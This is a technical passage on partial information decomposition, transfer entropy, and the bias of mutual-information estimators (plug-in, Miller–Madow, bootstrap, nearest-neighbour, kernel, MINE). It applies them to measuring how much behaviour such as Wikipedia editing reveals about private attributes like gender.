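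I(Y;X_2) = redundancy + information unique to X_2

I(Y;X_2|X_1) = information unique to X_2 + synergy

Conditioning on quarter 1 therefore removes the redundancy and adds the synergy, as Williams and Beer (2011) pointed out in *Generalized Measures of Information Transfer*. Copied quarters have only redundancy, and rotating shifts have only synergy.

Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the co-information equals redundancy minus synergy. According to *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information* (2016), researchers traditionally took a positive value as a sign of redundancy and a negative value as a sign of synergy, as if the two could not occur together. In the decomposition, both can be present and largely cancel each other out.

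Mutual information alone cannot determine the split. With two sources, the split has four unknown parts (redundancy, the information unique to each source, and synergy), but only three totals are known (what each source reveals alone and what they reveal together). Williams and Beer added a definition of redundancy, which determines the other three parts. For each value of Y, they take the smaller of the amounts that the two sources provide about that value, then average over the values.

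This definition gives a surprising result when the quarters are independent given gender. Each quarter provides 0.020 bits on average about a man and 0.137 about a woman. Since these amounts are the same for both quarters, the definition counts the entire 0.053 bits as redundant and none of it as unique. It therefore counts all of the 0.049 bits that quarter 2 adds as synergy, even though each quarter is separate evidence and useful by itself. This happens because the definition compares only how much the quarters reveal about each gender, not whether they reveal the same thing.

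*Modes of Information Flow* (James, Masante Ayala and colleagues, 2018) splits the transfer differently, using an idea from cryptography in which two parties try to agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper holds a third variable. The method approximates how much they can keep secret by blurring the third variable in whichever way leaves the least conditional mutual information between the parties, and it counts this minimum as "intrinsic". If Y and X_2 are the parties' variables and X_1 is the eavesdropper's, blurring X_1 cannot bring the conditional mutual information below 0.049 bits when the quarters are independent given gender. All of the transfer is then intrinsic and none of it is synergistic, which is the opposite of the result under Williams and Beer's definition. The two methods agree about copied quarters and rotating shifts.

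Researchers have not settled on a definition, and some combinations of desirable properties are impossible. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, proved that no decomposition can meet three conditions at once:

- No part is negative.
- Relabelling the values of a variable changes nothing.
- The parts obey a chain rule for combined targets, so that a source's contribution to gender and religion together is its contribution to gender plus its contribution to religion once gender is known.

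*Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) describes a case in which the parts add up to more than the total information. The sources are two fair bits and their exclusive-or, and the target is all three together. The total information is 2 bits, but the standard assumptions give three parts of 1 bit each.

Gutknecht (2026), in *Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known*, considered an observer who has already seen some sources, such as earlier quarters, and wants to split up the information the others add. One method takes the decomposition for all the sources, discards the parts already known, and regroups the rest. Another makes a new decomposition for each value of the known sources and averages the results. Gutknecht proved that, with three or more sources, the two methods cannot always agree unless some parts are negative.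 In the counterexample, restated in quarters, quarter 1 carries no information about Y but determines which of quarters 2 and 3 is an exact copy of Y, and the other is constant.

These disputes affect any claim about how much of a transfer comes from new evidence alone and how much comes from combining new evidence with old. The transfers themselves are unaffected, because they depend only on the joint probabilities of Y and the behaviour.

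### Transfer entropy and influence on Twitter

The term "information transfer" comes from research on how systems influence one another. In *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000), the physicist Thomas Schreiber looked for a way to tell from two series of measurements whether one system was affecting the other. The usual method was to compute the mutual information between one system's past and the other's present. Schreiber objected that this measure also reflects a shared history or a common input. Two lights that flash on and off in step have 1 bit of mutual information at every moment, even if neither affects the other.

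Schreiber's remedy was to condition on the target's own past. For a source A and a target B, the transfer entropy is:

T(A→B) = H(B_t|B_1:t-1) − H(B_t|B_1:t-1, A_1:t-1)

Transfer entropy measures how much A's past improves a prediction of B's present when B's past is already known. In practice, a limited stretch of history replaces the whole past. Transfer entropy between the two lights is zero because each light's past already determines what it will do next. Schreiber also applied the measure to the heart rate and breathing of a sleeping patient with sleep apnoea. The older measure was nearly the same in both directions, while transfer entropy was larger from heart to breath over a wide range of settings. Schreiber cautioned that both signals could be responding to a common trigger.

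Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2011), in *Information Transfer in Social Media*, used "information transfer" as another name for transfer entropy. They tried to find out which Twitter users influenced which others from only the times at which people posted links. For each connected pair, they measured how much one user's recent activity helped to predict whether the other would post, given the other's own recent activity, and corrected for bias from sparse data. The data covered 3.5 million tweets by about 800,000 users. The Brazilian politician Marina Silva had about as much total transfer to her followers as the American rapper Soulja Boy, who had six times as many followers.

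The highest transfers were all between promotional accounts. The top pair posted identical messages within seconds of each other. Transfer was also high in both directions between Silva and a Brazilian news service, although neither account had ever retweeted or mentioned the other. Ver Steeg and Galstyan attributed this to the coming election and its debates, which explained both accounts' activity.

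Rizoiu and colleagues cite the measure's use in social media, but their quantity measures something different. In the Twitter application, the target is a process that changes from moment to moment, and the formula conditions on the target's past. In the privacy setting, the private attribute Y is the same in every period, and the formula conditions on past behaviour. If Y were the target in Schreiber's formula, the result would always be zero, because a fixed attribute's past determines its present.

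The two formulas do match if the attribute is the source and the behaviour is the target. Because mutual information is symmetric, I(Y;X_t|X_1:t-1) is also the amount by which knowing Y improves a prediction of the next quarter's behaviour from earlier quarters. This is transfer entropy from Y to X, with a source that never changes. The transfer is one term of the chain rule, and it can be positive when something else, such as occupation, accounts for the whole association. The name therefore does not imply that behaviour sends something to the attribute, or that the attribute causes the behaviour. *Modes of information flow in collective cohesion* (Sattari, Basak and colleagues, 2020), a study of simulated groups of moving particles with leaders and followers, also notes that transfer entropy cannot identify causes unless researchers account for hidden variables.

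### The objection that conditioning creates dependence

Conditioning can remove an association between two variables, but it can also create one. James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015) made this point in *Information Flows?* in reply to Schreiber's assumption that conditioning on the past excludes the influence of shared history. In the example of rotating shifts, posting hours in quarter 2 are independent of shift work among all members, but reveal it completely among those who posted by day in quarter 1.

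The main example from James and colleagues has two series of zeros and ones. Series A is a fresh coin toss at each step, and each new value of series B is the exclusive-or of the previous values of A and B. The transfer entropy from A to B is 1 bit, which suggests that A supplies everything new in B, but A's past alone is useless for predicting B. If the analyst accounts for A's past first, all of the information seems to come from B's past instead. They concluded that the bit belongs to the two series jointly, and that using transfer entropy to assign it to A is a mistake.

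The second example shows the opposite error. Two series of coin tosses are independent, and each value of a third series is the exclusive-or of their previous values. The transfer entropy from each of the two to the third is zero, although together they determine it.

Williams and Beer had already found signs of the problem in Schreiber's recording of the sleeping patient. They split the transfer entropy into a part that depended on the target's current state and a part that did not. The part that did not was consistent with zero in both directions between heart and breath. By their definition of redundancy, the transfer entropy in these data was therefore all synergy, while the older measure Schreiber compared it with had detected only shared information.

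James and colleagues accept transfer entropy as a measure of reduced uncertainty and object only to interpreting it as a flow. The privacy measure relies only on the interpretation they accept, because it is the amount by which one more period reduces the uncertainty of an observer who has the full history. Their objection does apply to anyone who uses the transfers to attribute disclosure to particular periods. With rotating shifts, quarter 2 gets credit for the full bit only because it came second, and deleting either quarter would protect the members equally well.

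## Estimating by counting, and the bias of small samples

The examples so far treated the probabilities as known. In practice, researchers must estimate them from the records of a limited number of people. The simplest method, called the plug-in estimator, is to sort the people into groups, count them, and treat the observed shares as the true probabilities. This is accurate when every group is large, but with small groups it overestimates how much behaviour reveals, and the error grows quickly as histories get longer.

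### Bins, counts and software defaults

A quarterly edit count can take hundreds of values, so the first step is to divide its range into bins. Equal-width bins work badly here because a few very active people stretch the range, and nearly everyone else falls into the lowest bin. Equal-frequency bins each hold about the same number of people. The second step is to count the people in each combination of bin and attribute, such as men in bin 7. The third is to divide these counts by the total number of people, N, and use the results in the formulas for H(Y), H(Y|X) and I(Y;X).

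With several periods, each combination of bins is a separate cell. Someone in bin 7 in the first quarter and bin 3 in the second shares a cell only with people who were in the same bins in both quarters.

*Information-Theoretic Measures*, Meyer's manual for the R package infotheo, describes a typical set of defaults. The package uses equal-frequency bins and sets their number to the cube root of N. It applies the plug-in estimator unless the user chooses one of three alternatives, and it gives results in nats. Rizoiu and colleagues used this package for their Wikipedia editors, 6,936 of whom had declared a gender. The cube root of 6,936 is just over 19, so the default would be 19 bins of about 365 people each.

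### Why chance differences look like knowledge

Suppose the website with the 72/28 split has 6,936 members and their behaviour has nothing to do with gender. The share of men in a bin of 365 people will still rarely be exactly 72%. One bin may have 75% and another 69%, and the plug-in estimator treats these chance variations as real differences between the bins.

Chance errors in the proportions counted in each bin make the average entropy across the bins come out too low. The entropy of a binary attribute peaks at an even split and curves downwards on both sides, so an error towards certainty lowers the estimate by more than an equal error towards an even split raises it.

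The effect is largest in cells with few members. If a cell has two members, there is a 60% chance that they have the same gender, in which case the apparent entropy is zero. If they are a man and a woman, it is 1 bit. The average is 0.40 bits, less than half the true 0.855. A cell with one member always has an apparent entropy of zero, as if the behaviour had determined the gender.

H(Y) is underestimated much less because its estimate uses the whole sample at once. The plug-in estimate of I(Y;X) subtracts an H(Y|X) that is too low from a nearly correct H(Y), so on average it is too high. This systematic error is called finite-sample bias. The documentation of another R package, *Estimation of Entropy, Mutual Information and Related Quantities* (Hausser and Strimmer, 2021), describes the plug-in estimate of entropy as "strongly biased" when the sample is small and many cells are empty.

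### The size of the bias

If an attribute has k possible values and there are n people, the plug-in entropy is too low by about (k − 1)/(2n) nats on average, provided n is large. The bias of mutual information follows in three steps:

1. In a cell with n_x people, the entropy is too low by (k − 1)/(2n_x). The cell's weight in H(Y|X) is n_x/N, so it contributes an error of (k − 1)/(2N), whatever its size.
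2. With r cells, H(Y|X) is too low by r(k − 1)/(2N).
3. H(Y) is too low by (k − 1)/(2N), which offsets the error of one cell.

The estimate of I(Y;X) is therefore too high by about:

(r − 1)(k − 1)/(2N) nats

Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the same term by treating each pair of values as one value of a single variable. The term depends only on the size of the table and the number of people, so it matters most when the real information is small. Bâ's example models a motor insurer's customers, with three age classes and four classes of claim. The true information that age gives about claims is 0.0097 nats. With 100 customers the bias is 0.03 nats, about three times the true value. Bâ considers the bias negligible from 500 customers upwards, which seems too generous, because at 500 it is still 0.006 nats, more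 than 60% of the true value.

The bias also affects comparisons between features, because a feature with more bins has a larger bias and can rank higher without revealing more. *Ranking by Dependence* (2012) corrects the plug-in estimate by subtracting d/(2N), where d is the table's degrees of freedom, (r − 1)(k − 1) for two variables.

When the true information is zero, theory also gives the spread of the estimates. Bâ explains that 2N times the estimate in nats then approximately follows a chi-square distribution with (r − 1)(k − 1) degrees of freedom, whose average is 2N times the bias. For 19 bins, a binary attribute and 6,936 people, the average false information is 0.0019 bits, and 95% of samples give less than 0.003 bits. A single-period estimate of 0.05 bits would therefore be far too large to be due to chance.

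### A burst of information from data that contain none

A longer history multiplies the number of cells. With B bins per period, t periods make B^t cells, and the bias of the information transfer in period t is:

B^(t−1) · (B − 1)(k − 1)/(2N) nats

Each further period multiplies this by B, so with 19 bins the false transfer in the second quarter is 19 times that in the first. The table applies the formula to 6,936 members whose behaviour is unrelated to gender and who are spread evenly over all the cells. It also shows what the plug-in estimator would return on average, based on the number of people likely to share each cell.

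| Quarters of history | Cells | False information by the formula (bits) | Average plug-in estimate (bits) | Estimated transfer in the latest quarter (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 361 | 0.037 | 0.039 | 0.037 |
| 3 | 6,859 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 130,321 | 13.6 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 2,476,099 | 257 | 0.854 | 0.020 |
| 6 | 47,045,881 | 4,893 | 0.855 | 0.001 |

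The formula fails from the third quarter onwards because it assumes that every cell holds many people. With 6,859 cells, there is about one person per cell, and 36% of members are alone in theirs. By the fourth quarter the formula gives 13.6 bits, although no estimate can exceed H(Y), which is 0.855 bits.

The estimated transfer in the last column rises to 0.51 bits and then falls almost to zero, although the true transfer is zero in every quarter. It falls because once nearly everyone has a unique history, the estimated uncertainty about the attribute is already close to zero, and another quarter of data can hardly reduce it further. The estimated instantaneous information stays at about 0.002 bits throughout. An analyst could easily misread these figures as evidence that early behaviour reveals the attribute and later behaviour adds little. This risk matters when interpreting the transfer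 curves in the Wikipedia study.

A larger sample does not solve the problem if the number of bins per period is the cube root of N, because three periods then always make about N cells, or one per person. A million people would get 100 bins per period and a million cells over three periods, and the false information would again be about 0.55 bits.

Real behaviour usually fills fewer cells, because many people do nothing in most quarters and everyone with a count of zero falls in the same bin. If 80% of members, chosen independently each quarter, make no edits and the rest spread evenly over the other 18 bins, the false information after three quarters is about 0.07 bits instead of 0.55. It grows to about 0.13 bits after four quarters, so skewed counts weaken and delay the false burst but do not remove it. Persistent habits also reduce the false information, because people who stay in the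 same bin fill only a few of the possible histories.

The bias therefore depends on the number of cells that people actually occupy. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) studies how a neural network divides its inputs into regions, and recommends reporting the "occupancy", the number of non-empty cells divided by the number of data points. As the occupancy approaches 1, the plug-in estimate approaches H(Y) for any labelling of the data. In the example above, the occupancy is 0.05 after two quarters, 0.63 after three and 0.97 after four.

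### Subtracting the bias

The oldest remedy is the Miller–Madow correction, which adds (m − 1)/(2N) nats to an estimated entropy, where m is the number of non-empty cells. An analyst can correct each of the three entropies in I(Y;X) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), or subtract the bias formula directly, with r as the number of either occupied cells or all possible cells. These versions agree when all the cells are well filled. After two quarters, subtracting the formula removes 0.037 of the 0.039 false bits.

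The Panzeri–Treves correction, which comes from neuroscience, also removes the leading term of the bias. It estimates how many cells could be occupied, since a small sample leaves some of them empty by chance. Ver Steeg and Galstyan tested it before measuring influence on Twitter. They simulated pairs of users in which the first posted at random, about once a day. In one version the second user ignored the first, and in the other each post by the first user temporarily raised the second user's rate of posting. The history recorded whether each user had posted in the past hour and whether they had posted in the two hours before that.

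Ver Steeg and Galstyan ran 200 such pairs and plotted the average estimate against the length of the observation. Without correction, short observations gave transfer estimates that were systematically too high, though pairs with real influence still scored higher on average than pairs without it. The correction greatly reduced the error but did not eliminate it. This result is encouraging for short histories, but four yes-or-no facts allow only 16 joint histories, far fewer than the thousands in the quarterly example.

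Some researchers can avoid the problem by generating more data, though this is rarely possible in studies of people's past behaviour. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) applied the plug-in estimator, typically with the Panzeri–Treves correction, to samples that far outnumbered the possible values, so the remaining errors were very small.

### Resampling and extrapolation

The bootstrap estimates the bias by resampling the data. The analyst draws N people at random from the sample, putting each one back before the next draw, so some people appear several times and others not at all. The analyst repeats this many times, recomputing the estimate each time. The average amount by which the resampled estimates exceed the original one is the estimated bias, which the analyst subtracts from the original estimate. The spread of the resampled estimates gives an error interval.

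DeDeo, Hawkins and colleagues (2013), in *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows*, recommend this method when there are at least as many observations as cells. They used it to measure how well violence in one Afghan province predicted violence in a neighbouring one on the same day. They sorted each province's days into four types, giving a table of only 16 cells, and estimated the mutual information at 0.04 bits, with an error of 0.02. The corrected estimate can fall below zero, although true mutual information cannot, so they stress that reliable error ranges are needed to avoid reporting relationships that do not exist.

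The bootstrap fails when most people are the only person in their cell. Copies of the same person always have the same history and the same gender, so gender looks as certain in each resampled cell as in the original. If every person is the only one in their cell, the correction is close to zero, and the interval is narrow but around the wrong value.

Extrapolation works because the leading term of the bias is proportional to 1/N. The analyst repeats the estimate on random fractions of the sample, plots the results against the inverse of the fraction, and extends a straight line to zero, which represents unlimited data. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding*, did this for recordings of up to 11,523 nerve cells. They consider counting every pattern of activity feasible only for about ten cells, so they assumed that the cells respond independently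 once the stimulus is known and estimated each cell's response to each stimulus separately. Their corrections were small because of this assumption. For behaviour over time, the same assumption would mean that the quarters are independent given Y, which is usually false because people have habits.

The next table applies several of these methods to the three-quarter example, in which the true information is zero.

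| Method | Average estimate (bits) |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.55 |
| Miller–Madow applied to each entropy | 0.46 |
| Bootstrap correction | 0.44 |
| Extrapolation from the full sample and half of it | 0.42 |
| Bias formula with the occupied cells | 0.10 |
| Bias formula with all 6,859 cells | −0.16 |

Even the best result is about twice the 0.053 bits that the busy and quiet halves truly revealed in the earlier examples. The Miller–Madow correction does little here because the history alone and the history combined with gender occupy similar numbers of cells, so their corrections mostly cancel in the subtraction.

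*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* found the same failure in real data. At occupancies above 0.9, the average plug-in estimate was 2.941 bits, only 0.004 below the maximum. Subtracting the bias formula gave −2.462 bits, which is obviously wrong. Three more elaborate corrections gave plausible values, but all were within 0.07 bits of the maximum, so they had corrected almost nothing. The same study shows that stable estimates can still be biased. Across repeated training runs, the plug-in estimate varied by 0.148 bits at occupancies below 0.05 and by only 0.025 bits above 0.3, where it was much more biased.

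Computer security researchers face the same problem when they estimate how much a program's output reveals about a secret. In *Hybrid Statistical Estimation of Mutual Information and its Application to Information Flow*, Biondi, Kawamoto and colleagues (2018) list bias correction and confidence intervals among the main technical difficulties. They found that a leading tool, LeakWatch, computed the bias incorrectly when the analyst already knew the probabilities of the secret's values. Their method analyses some parts of the program exactly and samples only the rest, which reduces the error. People's behaviour has no source code to analyse, so every probability has to be estimated from the sample.

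### Pseudocounts and shrinkage

Bayesian estimators start from an assumption about the probabilities and revise it using the data. The usual method adds a pseudocount to every cell, as if the researcher had already seen a few people there. No cell is then empty, and a cell with only one person no longer looks certain. But the choice of pseudocount can dominate the result. After three quarters there are 13,718 combinations of history and gender, so a pseudocount of 1 would add 13,718 imaginary people to 6,936 real ones. A more flexible estimator, called NSB after Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek, averages over many sizes of pseudocount so that it favours no particular entropy value in advance.

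Shrinkage replaces each observed share with a compromise between it and a fixed target:

λ · target + (1 − λ) · observed share

Hausser and Strimmer (2008), in *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator*, used equal shares in all cells as the target and derived a formula that sets λ from the data. The noisier the observed shares, the closer λ is to 1. They compared nine estimators of entropy on simulated data with 1,000 cells and between 10 and 10,000 observations. The plug-in and Miller–Madow estimators did worst in three of the four scenarios. Pseudocounts of ½ and 1 did well when the probabilities were fairly even, but failed completely when a few cells held most of the probability. NSB, shrinkage and the Chao–Shen estimator did best in all four scenarios. Chao–Shen uses the number of cells with a single observation to estimate how much the sample has missed. Shrinkage was about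 1,000 times faster than NSB.

These results are for a single entropy. Mutual information is a small difference between large entropies, so a good estimate of entropy does not guarantee a good estimate of mutual information. Chao–Shen was one of the three elaborate corrections that stayed near the maximum in the neural network study. Shrinkage has a different weakness, which is that it pulls the estimate towards equal shares in all cells. In a table of history and gender, equal shares mean that behaviour reveals nothing about gender and that there are as many women as men. For the three-quarter example, Hausser and Strimmer's formula would set λ at about 0.91, so the estimate would be 91% target and 9% data. This would suppress most of the false information, but it would suppress a real association just as strongly.

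### Fewer cells

Using fewer cells is more dependable than applying a correction, since no correction works for a table with one person per cell. Ver Steeg and Galstyan point out that k yes-or-no facts about the past require on the order of 2^k observations. They removed inactive users, but a threshold high enough to guarantee accurate entropies would have removed almost everyone. They also used narrow bins for recent activity and wider ones for older activity, because people respond to most messages quickly and to a few only after a long time. For Twitter they used three periods of 10 minutes, 2 hours and 24 hours, which allow only eight possible histories per user.

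Coarser bins lose real information, as merging the four activity quarters into halves did earlier, and they only postpone the small-sample bias. With two bins per period, 6,936 people are enough for the first few periods, but ten periods make 1,024 cells, and the estimate then includes more than 0.1 bits of false information.

An analyst can keep the number of cells fixed by using a shorter history. Conditioning on the previous quarter alone gives I(Y;X_t|X_t-1), which needs only 361 cells with 19 bins. But this quantity differs from the one conditioned on the full history. It can count information that a person revealed two quarters earlier as new, and its values no longer add up to the total leakage. Other estimators avoid bins but need their own assumptions.

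### The shuffled-label baseline

A more direct check measures the false information in the data at hand. The analyst randomly reassigns the attribute among the people, leaves their behaviour unchanged, and runs the same estimator again. The shuffle preserves the base rates, skewed counts, persistent habits and number of occupied cells, but removes any real link between behaviour and attribute. The average estimate over many shuffles is the shuffled-label baseline. If hardly any shuffles give a value as high as the original estimate, chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

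The baseline needs no formula and works for any estimator, including one with a built-in correction. In the example above, it would show the same third-quarter burst and the same fall as the transfer curve, which would reveal that the curve was an artefact.

Subtracting the baseline does not always give the true information, however. After four quarters, the estimate from shuffled data is 0.83 bits out of a possible 0.855, so the difference can be at most about 0.02 bits, even if behaviour reveals gender completely. A small excess over a high baseline therefore leaves the amount of leakage unknown and is not evidence that it is small.

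For information transfer, a complete shuffle also tests the wrong hypothesis. The analyst wants to know whether the new quarter adds anything to what the earlier quarters reveal, but a complete shuffle removes the earlier information too. Shuffling the attribute only among people with the same history tests the right hypothesis. This works after one quarter, when each of the 19 groups has about 365 members. After four quarters, almost everyone has a unique history, so very few people can exchange labels.

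## Estimating without bins: neighbours, densities and neural networks

Binning ignores how close two values are. If one bin ends at 40 edits and the next at 90, a member with 41 edits counts as identical to one with 90 and as unrelated to one with 40. Three families of estimators avoid this by assuming that people who behave similarly are similarly likely to have the attribute. Nearest-neighbour methods compare each person with the few people most like them. Kernel methods turn each person's value into a smooth curve. Neural networks learn to distinguish real pairs of behaviour and attribute from mismatched ones. All three make better use of sparse data than counting, but they can still fail badly when records have many features.

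### Distances to the nearest neighbours

Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger (2004), in *Estimating Mutual Information*, introduced the standard nearest-neighbour method for two continuous measurements, x and y:

1. For each person, find the distance to their k-th nearest neighbour, where k is a small number such as 3. The distance between two people is the larger of their differences in x and in y.
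2. Count the other people whose x alone lies within that distance (n_x), and those whose y alone does (n_y).
3. Average over everyone:

I(X;Y) ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)] nats

The digamma function, ψ, is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers and lower than it for small ones. If x and y are strongly related, few people are close in one but not the other, so n_x and n_y are small and the estimate is high. Using the same distance for every count makes much of the error cancel.

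In simulations with unrelated variables, Kraskov and colleagues found that their estimates averaged zero, within statistical error, for every distribution they tried. They conjectured that this always holds but had no proof. If they are right, their method has a clear advantage over the plug-in estimator, which gives positive estimates on average for such data even though the true value is zero.

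Gender has no distances, so the method needs a change for a categorical attribute. Ross (2014), in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*, measures the distance from each person to the k-th nearest person with the same value of Y, and then counts everyone within that distance, m. If N_y people share the person's value of Y, the person contributes:

ψ(N) − ψ(N_y) + ψ(k) − ψ(m) nats

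Suppose 1,942 of a website's 6,936 members are women and, for one of them, the third-nearest woman by number of edits is the sixth-nearest member overall. Her contribution is 0.49 nats, or 0.71 bits. It is positive because women are half of the members close to her but only 28% of all members. Ordinary logarithms would give 0.84 bits. They overestimate on average because the search always stops at a woman, which exaggerates the local share of women.

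Ross compared this method with equal-frequency bins on simulated data sets of 10,000 points. The best bin size was about 100 points for one distribution and 600 for another. The categories were equally common in both, so an analyst would have had no obvious way to choose the bin size from the data. A low k worked well for both distributions.

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) suggests that the best k may be lower for a categorical attribute than for two continuous measurements. On the website, a woman's third-nearest woman is typically about as far away as her eleventh-nearest member overall, so the same k covers a wider range of behaviour.

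Ties cause problems, and edit counts have many because inactive members all score zero. Kraskov and colleagues recommend breaking ties with a tiny amount of random noise. Gao, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Mutual Information for Discrete-Continuous Mixtures*, showed that without this noise the original estimator can stay biased, however large the sample, when a variable mixes repeated values with a continuous range. Their version checks whether a person's k-th neighbour is at distance zero and, if so, replaces k with the number of people who have identical values. They proved that it converges to the true value under mild conditions, and it outperformed both binning and added noise in their experiments. When every value repeats, however, it becomes the plug-in estimator, with the same bias.

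The scale of measurement also affects the estimate. Replacing edit counts with their logarithms leaves the true mutual information unchanged but alters the distances. Kraskov and colleagues found that their method failed on one very skewed distribution but gave excellent results after a log transformation. With several features, the analyst must also put them on similar scales, or the feature with the largest numbers will determine who counts as a neighbour.

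### Kernel density models

A kernel method estimates how common each value of X is among people with a given value of Y. It replaces each person's value with a small bell curve and averages the curves separately for men and women, which gives a density for each. Bayes' rule then converts the densities into probabilities of gender. If a given number of edits raises the probability that a member is a woman from 0.28 to 0.44, each woman with that number contributes log₂(0.44/0.28), or about 0.65 bits. The estimate of mutual information is the average contribution over all members. Researchers have used this approach to measure what web traffic reveals.

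The result depends on the width of the curves, called the bandwidth. If the curves are very narrow, the density at each person's value comes almost entirely from that person's own curve. Behaviour then appears to determine gender, and the estimate approaches H(Y), as it does when each person has their own cell. If the curves are very wide, men and women appear to behave alike and the estimate falls towards zero. A common remedy is to choose the bandwidth that best predicts data left out of the fit.

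Changing the bandwidth does not solve the problem of having many features. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) argue in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* that if the smallest important detail in each feature covers a tenth of its range, methods based on bins, neighbours or kernels need far more than 10^d observations to give an accurate estimate for d features. They report that, in practice, these methods often fail beyond about ten dimensions.

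A stronger assumption can reduce the data needed. Li and colleagues assumed that neurons respond independently once the stimulus is known, and derived a bias proportional to the number of neurons. For 20 yes-or-no features, a binary attribute and 6,936 people, their formula gives a bias of about 0.004 bits, whereas a table of counts would need more than a million cells for the features alone.

The assumption failed to reproduce the strong correlations among 53 cells in a salamander's retina, and it can overstate how much behaviour reveals. If two quarters are identical and each reveals 0.053 bits, together they still reveal only 0.053 bits, but under this assumption the second quarter would count as new evidence and the estimate would be 0.102 bits.

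### Networks that detect mismatched pairs

Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, turned estimation into a task for a neural network. Their method, MINE, repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of people with their true attributes.
2. Shuffle the attributes to make mismatched pairs.
3. Use the network to compute a score, T(x,y), for each pair, and then calculate: average of T over real pairs − ln(average of e^T over mismatched pairs).
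4. Adjust the network slightly to increase this quantity.

If the averages were exact, no scoring function could raise the quantity above the true mutual information. The best possible score is ln(p(y|x)/p(y)), the gain per person from seeing the feature. With this score, the average over real pairs equals the mutual information and the second term is zero.

Belghazi and colleagues tested MINE on normally distributed variables. With one variable on each side, the estimates from MINE and the nearest-neighbour method were both almost indistinguishable from the true mutual information, but MINE was clearly more accurate with twenty on each side.

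A related method, InfoNCE, trains the network to match each person's behaviour to the right attribute among all those in a batch of B people:

I(X;Y) ≥ average of ln( e^T(x_i,y_i) / [(1/B) Σ_j e^T(x_i,y_j)] )

The ratio inside the logarithm cannot exceed the batch size B, so the estimate cannot exceed ln B nats, which is 7 bits for a batch of 128. This ceiling is irrelevant to a binary attribute, which has at most 1 bit of entropy.

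MINE has no such ceiling, but its estimates vary widely because a few mismatched pairs with very high scores can dominate the average of e^T. A variant called SMILE limits the scores in that term. This makes the estimates more stable, but they can exceed the true mutual information.

Overfitting is the more serious problem for privacy research. Abdelaleem and colleagues generated pairs of 500-dimensional records that shared 4 bits of information through ten hidden variables. With only 256 pairs, the estimate on the training data kept rising past 4 bits, while the estimate on new data rose briefly and then collapsed. A flexible network can similarly memorise a binary attribute such as gender for each unique record, so its training estimate can approach H(Y) even if behaviour reveals nothing about the attribute.

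### The logarithmic limit

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit that applies to every method, whether or not it uses a neural network. Suppose a method returns a lower bound on the mutual information, and that this bound is correct with a probability of at least 99% for any distribution. Then, for any sample of at least 50 observations, there is a probability of at least 96% that the bound is no higher than:

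2 ln N + 5 nats

The proof uses the fact that a small sample cannot distinguish a very large number of possible values from an even larger one. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of X, so a guaranteed minimum for the information is also a guaranteed minimum for the entropy. Suppose all N observations are different. They could come from a distribution with a practically unlimited number of values, or from one with only some multiple of N² values. Repeats are rare even in the second case, but the entropy there is at most the logarithm of the number of values, or about 2 ln N plus a constant. A method that has to be right in both cases therefore cannot guarantee a minimum above that limit.

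McAllester and Stratos also found an error in a theorem by Belghazi and colleagues that implied MINE needs only a moderate number of observations. In the corrected version, the number needed can grow exponentially with the range of the network's scores. McAllester and Stratos instead propose estimating two entropies separately and subtracting one from the other. The result isn't guaranteed to be an upper or lower bound on the mutual information, but it can be large without an enormous sample.

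The limit hardly matters for most private attributes. For 6,936 people it is about 32.7 bits, while gender on the example website has an entropy of 0.855 bits. At that sample size, the limit could matter only for an attribute with more than about 7 billion equally likely values, such as a person's identity among everyone on Earth. But a sample large enough to make the limit irrelevant can still be far too small to prevent overfitting.

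### A protocol that can report failure

Abdelaleem and colleagues designed a protocol to make neural estimates more trustworthy, and it works with several types of network. The analyst tracks the estimate on held-out data during training and reports the training estimate from the point where the held-out estimate peaks. Machine-learning researchers normally report results on held-out data, but Abdelaleem and colleagues argue that the held-out estimate tends to be too low, and they found the training estimate more accurate in their simulations. Their argument assumes that the network is already close to the best possible scoring function. If it is not, the reported value could be too high.

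The analyst then checks how the estimate depends on the amount of data:

- Divide the data into two equal parts, then three, and so on up to ten, and estimate the information in each part.
- Increase the number of dimensions in the network's internal summary until the estimates stop rising.
- If the estimates change along a nearly straight line as the parts shrink, extend the line to unlimited data and report the result with an interval.
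- If they do not, drop the smallest parts and try again. If no straight line fits, report that the estimate has failed.

With 256 of the 500-dimensional pairs, the protocol estimated the 4 bits almost exactly. It also worked on pairs of distorted 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, where the two images had only the digit in common. The true information was about 3.3 bits, and the protocol gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits from 16,384 pairs. On a standard test with two sets of 50 normally distributed variables, the true value was 1.62 nats. The protocol gave 1.60 ± 0.03 nats, and ordinary InfoNCE gave 1.40.

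These successes depended on a simple hidden structure. When Abdelaleem and colleagues spread the same 4 bits over 100 or 500 hidden variables instead of ten, the estimates were still far too low even with about 100,000 pairs. Analysts rarely know how many hidden variables link behavioural records to an attribute. A straight line is reassuring but not conclusive, because a network that is too simple or badly trained can also produce one.

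### No best estimator

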